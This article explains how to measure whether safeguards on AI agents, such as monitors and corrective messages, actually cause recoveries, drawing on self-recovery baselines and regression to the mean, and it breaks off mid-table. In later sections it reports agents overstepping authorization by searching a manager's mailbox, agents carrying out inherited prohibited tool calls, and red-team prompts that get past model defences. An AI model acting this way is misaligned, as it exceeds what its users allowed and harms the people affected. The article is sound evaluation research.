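# Telling What a Safeguard Achieved from What an AI Agent Would Have Recovered from Anyway

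## What does it mean for a safeguard to cause a good outcome?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command shell or a web browser, reads the result and chooses what to do next. A run is one complete attempt at a task (also called a trajectory, trace or rollout in papers). Agents go wrong during runs, and developers add safeguards to prevent or repair the damage: monitors that watch the steps, guardrails that block some of them, human reviewers, and automatic messages that tell the agent to change course. Every safeguard has a trigger, the rule or detector that determines when it acts.

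It is easy to count how many runs end well after a safeguard acts, but much harder to tell how many ended well because of it, since agents often recover unaided. A developer deciding whether a safeguard is worth using needs to know what it changed. Statisticians in medicine and education have worked on this type of problem for decades, and in 2026 several research groups applied methods from that work to agents.

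### A repeated failure and a message

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. It tries to run the project's tests from the shell, but the call fails because the agent hasn't set up the environment the tests need. It repeats the call twice and gets the same error each time. A monitor that counts failures then adds the message "This command has failed three times. Try something else." to the model's input before its next step. The agent runs the set-up script, the tests work, and the agent fixes the bug some steps later.

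Real monitors work much like this. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Meta in which a language model inspects the run at fixed intervals for misbehaviour such as loops and failing tool calls, and inserts guidance when it finds any. In one case, the agent had called the shell with the wrong arguments, and the guidance told it to run an activation script before the tests. Other monitors simply count repeated calls. The agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) checks whether the same call, with the same arguments, has come up three times among the last 20. If so, it skips the call for that turn and inserts a warning. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, one of which asks the user what to do after three identical calls in a row.

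In the failing tests example, the log contains only a message followed by a change of approach. This seems to show that the monitor helped, but other explanations fit the log just as well.

The agent may have been about to correct itself. It could see the error text with or without the monitor, and its fourth attempt might have differed from its third. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recovery as an agent's resolving an error through its own later reasoning and actions, without outside help. In the paper's example, an agent has already established that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, yet it keeps switching between the two pages and learns nothing new. Then it picks the product that fits. A corrective message sent during the last switch would have looked like a success. In the paper's collection of runs, agents recovered unaided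 from 725 of 1,403 errors. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that an occasional misuse of a tool often does no lasting damage, because the agent reads the error and corrects it at the next step. The Meta team's monitor runs alongside the agent without pausing it, so its guidance sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered and was redundant.

The environment may have made the error harmless. Perhaps the call failed because a service was down for a minute and the next attempt would have gone through whatever the agent did, or perhaps the failed step was a check that the task never needed. Many errors are survivable in this way. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on simulated household tasks and at one point blanked out what the environment had returned to it. The agent still completed 72% of 75 tasks, compared with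 81% when it saw everything. Those figures do not separate tasks that never depended on the missing text from tasks in which the agent worked around the gap.

Or the monitor may have picked the run at an unusually bad moment. A trigger that waits for three failures selects runs at a low point, and they tend to look better afterward whether or not anyone intervenes. This is regression to the mean, which happens when you select cases for an extreme reading that was partly due to chance.

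Several of these accounts can be true of the same run, and the message may still have done some of the work.

### The outcome that nobody sees

A run has two potential outcomes, Y1 if the safeguard acts and Y0 if it does not. Each equals 1 if the run ends well and 0 if it ends badly. The safeguard's effect on that run is the difference, Y1 − Y0.

This way of thinking about causes owes much to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). Rubin concluded that researchers should assign treatments at random whenever possible, but that using carefully controlled nonrandomized data is reasonable and in many cases necessary. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) built a general account of causation on Rubin's model and named its central difficulty the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both Y1 and Y0 on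 the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. In the story above, the monitor acted and the run ended well, so Y1 = 1. The message saved the run if Y0 was 0 and did not affect the outcome if Y0 was 1, but the log has no entry for Y0.

Holland gives two examples. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot spend the same year on the old one, so nobody can see both results. Anyone can flick a light switch and see the room both ways, but comparing the two assumes that nothing else changes in between. That assumption would look poor if the light had already been going on and off by itself. Agents fall somewhere between these cases. An evaluator can save the state of a run and continue it twice, which no teacher can do with a child. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two continuations can end differently even when nobody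 intervenes in either, just as the light could change without anyone touching the switch.

Holland calls relying on sameness between trials the scientific solution. His statistical solution is to estimate the average of Y1 − Y0 over a population instead of the difference in a single case. That average equals the average of Y1 minus the average of Y0, so the two averages can come from different runs, some with the safeguard and others without. This works provided that the way runs ended up in the two groups doesn't itself favour good outcomes in either one.

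The definition leaves two things open, and studies fill them in differently. The first is what the safeguard is compared with. Holland insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and "without the safeguard" can mean that the agent carries on alone, that a person steps in, or that the run stops. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of a harness, the software that supplies a model's tools and controls what it reads. In the untreated configuration, a run ended as soon as its transcript filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. The treated configuration shortened older tool results so that runs could continue, and it also responded to repeated failures. Part of the measured effect therefore comes from allowing the agent to keep working.

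Whether a safeguard caused a good outcome also depends on how the outcome is defined. Nanda and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent dropped the particular misbehaviour and made clear progress in the 15 steps after the guidance. Xiao and colleagues counted completed tasks. A run can count as recovered without completing the task, since guidance may well break a loop but leave the bug unfixed.

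### Rescues and disruptions

Every run could end well or badly with the safeguard, and well or badly without it, so it belongs to one of four groups. Some runs recover either way and some fail either way. A rescue ends well only with the safeguard, and a disruption (which some papers call harm) ends well only without it. The statistics blog post *a counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (2021) divides patients in a drug trial the same way, into those who always die, those who always survive, those who die unless they take the drug and those who die only if they take it.

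The safeguard's average effect is the mean of Y1 − Y0 over all runs. Runs that recover either way or fail either way contribute 0, each rescue contributes +1, and each disruption contributes −1. The average effect is therefore the rescue rate minus the disruption rate, where both rates are shares of all runs.

An invented example puts numbers to this. Suppose that a monitor flags 100 runs and that somebody knows both potential outcomes of each.

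| Kind of run | With the safeguard | Without it | Number of runs | Y1 − Y0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | Ends well | Ends well | 50 | 0 |
| Fails either way | Ends badly | Ends badly | 10 | 0 |
| Rescue | Ends well | Ends badly | 32 | +1 |
| Disruption | Ends badly | Ends well | 8 | −1 |

With the safeguard, 50 + 32 = 82 runs end well, so the recovery rate, meaning the share of treated cases that end well, is 82%. Without it, 50 + 8 = 58 runs would end well, or 58%. The effect is 24 percentage points, which is also 32 minus 8. A developer who has only the treated runs sees 82 that end well and 18 that don't. The developer can't tell from those runs that 50 of the 82 would have ended well without the safeguard, or that the safeguard caused 8 of the 18 failures.

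A safeguard that does nothing could produce the same 82%, if 82 of the runs would recover either way and the other 18 would fail either way. The two figures, 82% and 58%, still don't determine the mix of cases, because 24 rescues and no disruptions would also produce them. An evaluator can compute the effect exactly from the two percentages alone, but can only put bounds on how many of the recoveries the safeguard caused.

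*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) writes the same sum in a form that is useful for deciding whether to switch a safeguard on. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the safeguard, r the share of those failures that it rescues, and d the share of the would-be successes that it disrupts. The change in the success rate is then p·r − (1 − p)·d. In the invented example, p is 42%, r is 32 out of 42, or about 76%, and d is 8 out of 58, or about 14%, which again gives 24 points. (The paper calls r the recovery rate, which is a different quantity from the 82% above. Papers in this field use the term in both senses.) The safeguard helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), here about 15%. If the trigger were less selective, so that only one in ten flagged runs was heading for failure, the same message with the same r and d would lower the success rate.

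Disruptions are common in practice. Xiao and colleagues gave their household agent an observation that was two steps out of date, then continued each run twice from the same saved state, once with a *refresh*, in which the agent looks at its surroundings again, and once without. Over 106 tasks, the refresh rescued 17 and disrupted 10. That is a net gain of 7 tasks, or 6.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 16.0. The average effect could therefore be positive or negative, even though the refresh changed the outcome of about a quarter of the tasks. When the observation was correct, the refresh rescued 2 tasks and disrupted 6.

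In Lewis's comparison, when the context window was wide enough not to matter, the treated agent solved 101 of 169 coding tasks and the untreated agent solved 102. The agent solved 9 tasks only with the treatment and 10 only without it. Some or all of these 19 differences may be chance variation rather than effects of the treatment, because each task got a single run per configuration, both runs started from scratch, and the study did not measure how much outcomes vary between repeated runs. With a tight window, the agent solved 34 tasks only with the treatment and 5 only without it, a split far too lopsided to be chance. That result reflects the whole treatment, including the shortened text, and Lewis leaves it to a later experiment to determine what the response to repeated failures adds.

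In the experiments of Vasudev and colleagues, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps of runs where the agent would have succeeded at once. The system intervened when a *critic*, a small language model trained to predict that a run will fail, raised an alarm. It then either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the agent's context. Undoing a single action at the outset often led the agent to abandon a correct answer and start an unnecessary search. This set off further alarms, and agents frequently did not recover even with plenty of steps left.

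### A good detector, a good ending and a changed ending

Reports on safeguards tend to mix up three questions, and a safeguard can do well on two of them and badly on the other.

*StateMirror* (2026) presents a checker for coding agents that compares each proposed tool call with the actual state of the environment before the call runs. Its precision is 0.940, meaning that 94% of the calls it flags are faulty. Precision measures how often the checker's alarms point to real problems, so it would be the same if nobody acted on the alarms.

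According to the same paper, feedback from the checker led to the repair of 95% of invalid calls. This is a recovery rate, which measures how often treated cases end well. Agents also repair faulty calls after an ordinary error message, and the 95% doesn't show how many of these calls they would have repaired that way. (The paper also reports a 15.8% reduction in task time, which is closer to a measure of effect because a reduction implies a comparison.) The best-known figure from the Meta monitor is also a recovery rate. In 5,194 runs that received one piece of guidance, a language model acting as judge found that the agent recovered in 91%. Nanda and colleagues took these runs from the treated half of a randomised trial, but there is no matching figure for the untreated half. If 85% of comparable runs would have dropped the misbehaviour anyway, the guidance raised the rate by 6 percentage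 points; if 20% would have, it raised the rate by 71. The 91% is also partly a result of how the runs were sorted. A run that does not respond to guidance is more likely to trigger a second round, which moves it into the group with several interventions, where the rate was 79%.

Only the question of whether the treatment changed the outcome is about Y1 − Y0, and accurate detection does not answer it. Vasudev and colleagues' critic had an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a set of questions that require several facts to answer, the version that undid actions lowered one model, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% correct to 38% and left another, GLM-4.7, at 70%. The critic was slightly less accurate on MiniMax's runs, at 0.90, but that difference is far too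 small to explain a fall of 26 points. The models responded differently to being interrupted. Even a flawless critic would not have achieved much, since the researchers calculated that intervening only in runs that failed without help would have produced a gain of between 4 and 8 points.

Xiao and colleagues built this distinction into their system, which separately estimates whether the agent has received a faulty observation and how likely the task is to succeed with and without a refresh. To train those estimates, they needed runs continued under both conditions. Records of ordinary runs would not have been enough. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about benchmark results in general. An analyst can search stored runs for moments when intervening looks promising, but cannot tell from those runs alone what intervening would have done.

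## How often do agents recover without help?

In medicine, the natural history of a disease is the course it takes without treatment. A natural-history baseline for agents similarly records how often and how fast errors resolve when nobody intervenes. It gives an average Y0 for a population of runs. Duan and colleagues published such a baseline, ReInBench, in October 2026, and the count of 725 self-recoveries in 1,403 errors comes from it.

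### Errors that nobody corrected

The errors come from 1,259 stored runs. In 986 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 worked on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In the other 273, GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

Two language models independently marked the errors in the runs. Three researchers then checked every annotation, and where the models had disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels together. For each error, they recorded the onset (the first step where the error occurs) and the step, if any, where the agent visibly noticed it. They also wrote down what would count as fixing that error, and dated the recovery to the first step where the recorded state met that criterion. In one run, an agent searching for flights selected the browser's address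 bar instead of the departure field at step 3. It typed "SEA" there at step 4, noticed the mistake at step 5, and reopened the airline's site at step 8. Consecutive failed repairs belong to the same error, but a mistake that comes back after a successful repair counts as a new one.

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors in the desktop tasks (54.8%) and from 66 of 201 in the web tasks (32.8%). The median recovery took two steps from the onset of the error on the desktop and three on the web, while the slowest took 78 and 48. Noticing the error usually took about one step, but repair time varied much more. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly noticed its error and got past it while carrying on with the task.

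The 22-point gap between desktop and web may come mostly from how the tasks were run and recorded. A different model did the web tasks, through a different interface. The stored web runs also contain no screenshots, so the annotators often needed later feedback from the page before they could credit a recovery, and some recoveries may have produced no such feedback.

The desktop tasks allow a fairer comparison between models, because all three attempted largely the same ones.

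| Model | Errors | Recovered, all desktop tasks | Recovered, tasks where all three models made errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 588 | 45.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 343 | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 271 | 60.9% | 52.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors than its predecessor and recovered from a larger share of them. The difference is almost as large on the shared tasks. The models also tended to fix their errors on different tasks. Of the shared tasks on which at least one model fixed all its errors, all three did so on only 7.8%, and just one did so on 52.9%. Some of that variation must be due to chance, since each model attempted each task once.

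All the models in ReInBench are considerably older than the strongest models of late 2026, and recovery rates may have risen or fallen since. A stronger model probably repairs more of its mistakes, but it also makes fewer easy ones, so the errors that remain could be harder to repair. Kimi K2.5 made the fewest errors of the three desktop models, yet recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

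If about half of all errors go away, a monitor should ideally act only on the other half. Duan and colleagues tested how well a program can tell the two apart when the error occurs. Their predictor, ReCoF, combines classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's prediction, using the goal and up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. On desktop tasks not used in training, it was right about 74% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. These results are modest, because the published scores imply that always predicting recovery would have been right 56%, 63% and 67% of the time, respectively. Roughly three in ten of the errors that ReCoF predicted would persist went away anyway, and it missed between 25% and 41% of all the errors that did persist.

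The researchers also gave ReCoF the location of the error, which a working monitor would not have. No intervention followed its predictions, so it is unknown how many of the persistent errors a corrective message could have fixed.

### Does one recovery lead to another?

Duan and colleagues conclude that recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later errors of the same type. They paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were of the same type, and in 47.5% of pairs where the types differed. Repairs of errors of the same type also tended to get faster, or at least no slower.

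The same numbers could arise without any learning, although an agent may well learn from its first repair, which normally stays in its context. Some kinds of error, such as text typed into the wrong field, are easy to fix both times. A pair enters the data only if the agent recovered from the first error, which selects for easy errors, easy tasks and better models. The pairing also gives extra weight to runs with many errors. An agent that makes the same slip five times and fixes it every time contributes ten pairs, all ending in recovery.

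So the finding is an association. To test the causal claim, an experimenter would have to vary only the first recovery, perhaps by deleting the record of it from the agent's context before the later error occurs.

The link between fixing errors and finishing the task has a similar weakness, because easy tasks would lead to more of both. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they fixed all their errors, 18.0% of those in which they fixed some, and 20.6% of those in which they fixed none.

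### Good outcomes without a repair

The agent still passed in 20.6% of the runs where every error remained. Some of those errors were presumably harmless. Others may have done damage that the benchmark does not check for. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that OSWorld's scoring inspects only the parts of the computer that matter to the task, so an agent can cause harm elsewhere and still pass.

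In the extreme case, an agent passes by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, which talk to a simulated customer and can look up and change records in a database. It compares the final state of the database with the correct one and, in some tasks, searches the agent's replies for required text. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse these requests, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

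Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks, so it must have failed some that the idle agent passed. It could only have failed those by changing the database when nothing should change.

With a guardrail that blocked every change to the database, even an incompetent agent would pass the same 38% of airline tasks. An evaluator who didn't know the idle agent's score could easily credit the guardrail with those passes. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark report a trivial agent's score, which OSWorld's original report did not include.

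Developers have revised τ-bench several times since. *SABER* (2025) corrected contradictory booking policies and filled in missing instructions, such as which of several credit cards to charge. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The maintainers added corrected task sets in March 2026 and now mark the original release as outdated, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Τ bench*. When Yano, Hirako and colleagues adapted the benchmark into Japanese for *J-tau* (2026), they found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks they started from were still invalid.

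These revisions mostly fix wrong answer keys and impossible or ambiguous instructions. A task can be well posed even if the agent should refuse it, so an idle agent may still pass some of the revised tasks. The 38% figure applies to the original airline tasks, and anyone using a later version has to measure the idle agent's pass rate again. Even on the original retail tasks, the count varies a little. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of 115, or about 4%.

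### Recovery from unsafe states

An ordinary error, such as clicking on the wrong field, usually gets in the way of the task, so further work tends to expose it. There is little reason to expect agents to recover as often from unsafe behaviour, such as deleting records they should keep, because it may not get in the way of the task.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Self-ReSET*, 2026) studied models that reason at length before they answer. A separate guard model labels the reasoning safe or unsafe as it reads. They define the recovery rate as the share of runs with reasoning labeled unsafe that still end in a safe answer. This rate depends on the guard as well as the model, because harmless reasoning that the guard flags by mistake will usually end in a safe answer and count as a recovery.

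In a harder test, two small models continued from reasoning that had gradually taken on a harmful purpose. Neither ever recovered before training, but after Zhang and colleagues trained them on their own unsafe reasoning, they recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time. The models were answering questions without tools, so these figures can't be carried over to agents, but they do show that the rate of unaided recovery can be zero.

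In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent takes over another agent's unfinished harmful work. A model with weakened refusals began a run in each of 20 scenarios, up to a prohibited tool call that had not yet gone through. A successor model then received this history and the instruction "Continue". The four models in the main comparison carried out the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of scenarios. They did harm in 0% to 5% of scenarios when given legitimate tasks from a clean start.

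Wu and colleagues warn against counting every run without harm as a recovery. When they cut the inherited history short, one model did no harm in any of 60 runs, but it also completed none of them safely. Of those runs, 22 timed out and 38 ended with the matter unresolved. A baseline for unsafe states therefore needs separate counts for runs in which the agent puts things right, refuses, or stalls. The experiment also used synthetic histories and ran each scenario once per condition, so it measures how models respond to a planted unsafe state, not how often they recover from one they created themselves.

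Recovery can also be temporary. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) note that an agent that has drifted, or silently departed from its original task, may return to the task for a few steps and then leave it again. This could happen, for instance, because a call that serves an attacker's purpose also happens to serve the user's. They raise this as a theoretical possibility but do not measure it, and their method assumes it does not happen. Still, an evaluator who checks a run only once after an alert could do so while the agent is briefly back on task.

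Drift can also persist after its cause is removed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rewrote an agent's description of itself to favour quick decisions over caution, let the agent build up memories under the new description, and then restored the old one. About two-thirds of the change in behaviour remained. The test used only five tasks and one small model, so it shows little more than that this can happen.

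Agents cannot recover from some actions. El Hamraoui and colleagues call a change to the environment irreversible if, when the agent tries to recover, it has no operation that would restore the earlier state using the information available to it. Rolling back the agent's message history does not restore the environment. The spontaneous recovery rate for irreversible actions is zero by definition, and averaging them with misplaced clicks will hide them. *SABER* found that in a benchmark's airline tasks, each additional wrong action that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92%.

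### How to build a baseline

An evaluator first needs the same starting point for runs with and without the safeguard. ReInBench starts counting at the onset of each error, which annotators identified in hindsight. A monitor acts later, once it has detected something, and by then the agent has already recovered from many errors.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of this difference. Of every 100 desktop errors, about 55 end in recovery. The median time is two steps, so at least half of those recoveries have happened by the second step after onset. That leaves at most 73 open errors, of which at most 28, or about 38%, will still resolve. If a monitor waits two steps and then flags every error still open, its developer should therefore expect no more than 38% of those errors to resolve unaided. Using the full 55% as the baseline would make the monitor look worse than it is. Recoveries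 should be counted from when the trigger fires or, in untreated runs, from when it would have fired. Developers can find that point by running the detector in shadow mode, where it logs its alerts but nobody acts on them.

The follow-up window is how long a case has to resolve. Nanda and colleagues gave the agents at Meta 15 steps, while ReInBench follows each error until the run ends. If the window is short, a safeguard that only speeds up repairs will seem to have caused them, because the slower unaided repairs happen after the window closes. A long window removes that apparent effect, although the saved steps may be worth having. It is best to report the share of cases resolved at several points, such as 5, 15 and 50 steps. If drift may come and go, a recovery should count only if it lasts to the end of the window.

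Many runs end before the window closes, and the reason matters. If an agent declares the job finished while the error still stands, it has failed to recover, and the evaluator should count it that way. If a server crashes, nobody knows how the run would have gone. For cases like the crash, medical statisticians use a method from Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958). Let nₖ be the number of errors still open and under observation just before step k, and rₖ the number that resolve at that step. The estimated share resolved by step t is then

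1 − (1 − r₁/n₁)(1 − r₂/n₂) … (1 − rₜ/nₜ).

A run that crashes counts toward nₖ until the crash, then drops out. The method assumes that runs that drop out would have fared like those that stay. That assumption is reasonable when a power cut ends the run, but plainly wrong when the run ends because the agent gives up.

Excluding runs that should count as failures can greatly inflate a score. Yano and colleagues found that τ-bench's software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults. It retried them up to three times and, if the fault persisted, excluded the run from the score. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended 75 of 150 airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, its score was 28.7%.

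A baseline also goes out of date with every new model version. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovers from 64% of its errors with a safeguard, and a developer compares this with the 44% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed unaided on the same tasks. The safeguard will seem to add 20 points even if Sonnet 4.5 would have recovered just as often without it. The harness can matter as much as the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* notes that one of the harnesses supplied with τ-bench ends the run at a malformed tool call while another tolerates it, so the agent can recover from that error only in the second.

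A single run also doesn't reliably show how a task usually ends. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), three models each attempted the same 200 customer-service tasks 50 times. Depending on the model, 94 to 123 of the tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The researchers had screened the tasks beforehand, so the proportion may differ elsewhere, but a baseline with one run per task leaves a lot to chance.

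### Eysenck's borrowed baseline

Collecting a baseline is expensive, so researchers may want to use a recovery rate published elsewhere instead. They call a comparison group from outside the study an external control. A famous dispute in psychology shows how using one can go wrong.

In *The Effects of Psychotherapy* (1952), the psychologist Hans Eysenck asked whether therapy helped people with neurosis, a diagnosis that then covered anxiety, phobias and milder depression. Across 24 studies of more than 7,000 patients, he counted 44% as improved after psychoanalysis and 64% after other kinds of psychotherapy. He compared these patients with two other groups. New York's state hospitals had discharged 72% of their neurotic patients as recovered or improved. Of 500 people who had claimed disability insurance for neurosis and seen only their family doctors, 72% had recovered within two years.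 Eysenck concluded that roughly two-thirds of neurotic patients get better within about two years with or without psychotherapy, and that the data did not support the claim that therapy helps, though he acknowledged that the comparison was rough.

Critics attacked nearly every part of Eysenck's comparison of treated and untreated patients. Rosenzweig, in *A Transvaluation of Psychotherapy* (1954), argued that the groups differed in how ill the patients were and in what counted as recovery. Discharge from a hospital, a return to work and a therapist's judgment are different outcomes. Similarly, an agent fixing an error is a different outcome from it completing the task.

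The baseline patients had also received treatment, such as the sedatives, suggestion and reassurance that family doctors gave the insurance claimants. Similarly, ReInBench counts an agent's recovery as unaided even if it came from a retry or reflection routine built into the agent. A developer whose agent has no such routine can't assume it will recover as often.

Researchers also had to decide how to count patients who left treatment early. Eysenck counted those who broke off psychoanalysis as failures, though he noted that excluding them would raise the improvement rate to about two-thirds. In *The Evaluation of Therapeutic Outcomes* (1971), Bergin reexamined the old reports and showed how much the results depended on such choices. For one institute in Berlin, Eysenck had calculated an improvement rate of 39%, while Bergin could defend a rate of 91%. Bergin also collected other studies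 of patients who had received little or no treatment and found a median recovery rate of about 30%, less than half of Eysenck's figure for such patients.

In *The Effects of Psychotherapy: A Reevaluation Based on Dosage* (1991), McNeilly and Howard reanalysed Eysenck's own data and estimated that patients improved as much in about 15 sessions of therapy as they would in two years without it. Even if the same number of people eventually recover either way, recovering sooner is a substantial benefit.

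These objections show only that the borrowed 72% could not establish whether therapy worked. A developer who compares an agent's record before and after installing a safeguard has much the same problem if the model, the tasks or the scoring changed in the meantime. The randomised trial at Meta avoids this problem because it has its own untreated half. Psychotherapy researchers eventually used control groups too. *Meta-Analysis of Psychotherapy Outcome Studies* (Smith and Glass, 1977) combined 375 controlled evaluations and found that the average client was better off after therapy than 75% of comparable people who had not received it.

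## Why do cases picked for being bad improve on their own?

People tend to see a therapist when they feel worst, just as a monitor raises an alert when a run looks worst. Some of the improvement that follows can be real recovery. The rest is regression to the mean, which happens because the bad luck in the first measurement doesn't carry over to the next.

In the unaided recoveries that Duan and colleagues counted, the agent got past its error. Regression to the mean is different because it doesn't require any change in the agent. It can happen between two runs that start from scratch, where the agent has no memory of the first run and so can't have learned from it.

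### Tall parents and shorter children

The term "regression to the mean" goes back to Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. Galton multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights. On average, the children were only two-thirds as far from the population's mean height as their parents were. For example, parents 3 inches taller than average had children about 2 inches taller than average.

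This pattern appears whenever two measurements are imperfectly correlated and somebody selects cases by one of them. Galton thought the cause was ancestry, because a child also inherits from remote ancestors, whose average height is that of the population. But his own table shows the same pattern in reverse. When he started from the sons, the parents were only a third as far from the mean as the sons were. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because the average height of two parents varies less than the height of one son.) Parents don't inherit their height from their children, so ancestry can't be the whole explanation.

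It also doesn't mean that everybody ends up average, because new extreme cases replace the old ones. As he pointed out, so many people are of roughly average height that an exceptionally tall man is more often the unusual son of fairly ordinary parents than the typical son of very tall ones.

### How big is the shift?

Let X1 and X2 be two measurements of the same case, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread. Let ρ be the correlation between them: 1 if the first measurement predicts the second perfectly, 0 if it doesn't help at all. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected second measurement of a case that first measured x is

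E[X2 | X1 = x] = μ + ρ(x − μ).

On average, then, a fraction ρ of the case's distance from the mean remains and the rest disappears.

Most triggers select every case above a cutoff, so the formula needs adapting. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the mean, the selected cases will fall on average by

(1 − ρ)σφ(z)/(1 − Φ(z)).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The ratio φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) is the average distance of the selected cases from the mean, in standard deviations.

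Suppose a monitor gives runs a risk score with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation between one score and the next is 0.6. It raises an alert at one standard deviation above the mean, which flags about 16% of runs. Since φ(1) is 0.242 and 1 − Φ(1) is 0.159, the flagged runs are on average 1.525 standard deviations, or 7.6 points, above the mean. Without any intervention, their next score will average 4.6 points above the mean, a drop of about 3 points. A developer who sends a message after every alert could easily credit the message with the whole drop.

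Even statisticians have got this calculation wrong. *How Much of the Placebo 'Effect' Is Really Statistical Regression?* (Senn, 1988), a letter about a paper of the same name, pointed out that the paper had used the formula for a single value and put the cutoff in place of x. In the monitor example, that mistake would give a fall of 2 points, which is too small because the flagged runs lie beyond the cutoff. The abstract of *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, notes that the effect becomes more noticeable as measurement error grows.

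### Rerunning only the failures

The effect is just as strong when each run either passes or fails. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and an agent has a 20% chance of failing each task in one half and a 60% chance of failing each task in the other. In a first round, it fails 100 of the easier tasks and 300 of the harder ones, 400 in all.

A developer makes a change that has no effect and reruns the 400 failed tasks. The agent now fails 20 of the 100 easier tasks and 180 of the 300 harder ones. The failure rate on these tasks has dropped from 100% to 50%, so the change appears to have fixed 200 of them.

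If the developer had also rerun the 600 tasks that passed, the agent would have failed 200 of them (80 easier and 120 harder). That would bring the total to 400 failures, the same as before. The agent is no better, and the improvement exists only among the tasks the developer chose to rerun.

The formula for a single value gives the same answer. The correlation between two runs is 1/6 in this example, the mean failure rate is 0.4, and a failure counts as 1, so the expected failure rate on the rerun is 0.4 + (1/6)(1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

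*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used the intraclass correlation to measure how consistent real agents are. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task, and it can stand in for ρ. On GAIA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, it ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 depending on the model. On FRAMES, which tests retrieval and reasoning, it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71. If 40% of runs fail, a plain rerun would turn 42% of failures into passes at the lowest GAIA figure and 14% at the highest.

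### Patches, attack prompts and overstepping agents

Developers often test a patch on the failures that prompted it, which is like the rerun example but with a patch added. Repeating the test a few times doesn't help much if the standard for passing is low. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) describes accepting a repair to a failed run when two of three replays succeed. If the replays started from scratch on the 400 failed tasks above, a repair that did nothing would pass this test on about 49% of them. Replays that keep the failed run's early steps might succeed less often, since the agent's mistakes would still be in its context, but measuring how often requires replays without the repair.

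Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, face a similar problem when they keep only the prompts that worked. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts, each with a 5% chance of getting past the model's defences on any attempt. About 50 succeed, and the team saves them as a test set. After developers patch the model, two or three of the 50 succeed. The success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 5%, but about as many would have succeeded on a second try against the old model. The team can check this by running the saved prompts again on both versions.

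How much this matters depends on how consistently the bad behaviour recurs. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that do more than they are allowed to, without an attacker prompting them. In their example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searches a manager's mailbox for useful background. They gave 13 models 648 such tasks and ran each task four times.

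The published persistence ratio is the share of tasks that drifted at least once divided by the share of runs that drifted. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it is 1.16, so tasks that drifted at least once did so in about 86% of their runs. That 86% includes the run that first showed the problem, so it is not the chance that a rerun will drift. The published numbers do put limits on that chance, because the drifting runs can be spread over the tasks in only a limited number of ways. The last column below gives those limits for picking a drifting run at random and running the same task again.

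| Model | Runs that drifted | Tasks that drifted at least once | Chance that a rerun drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
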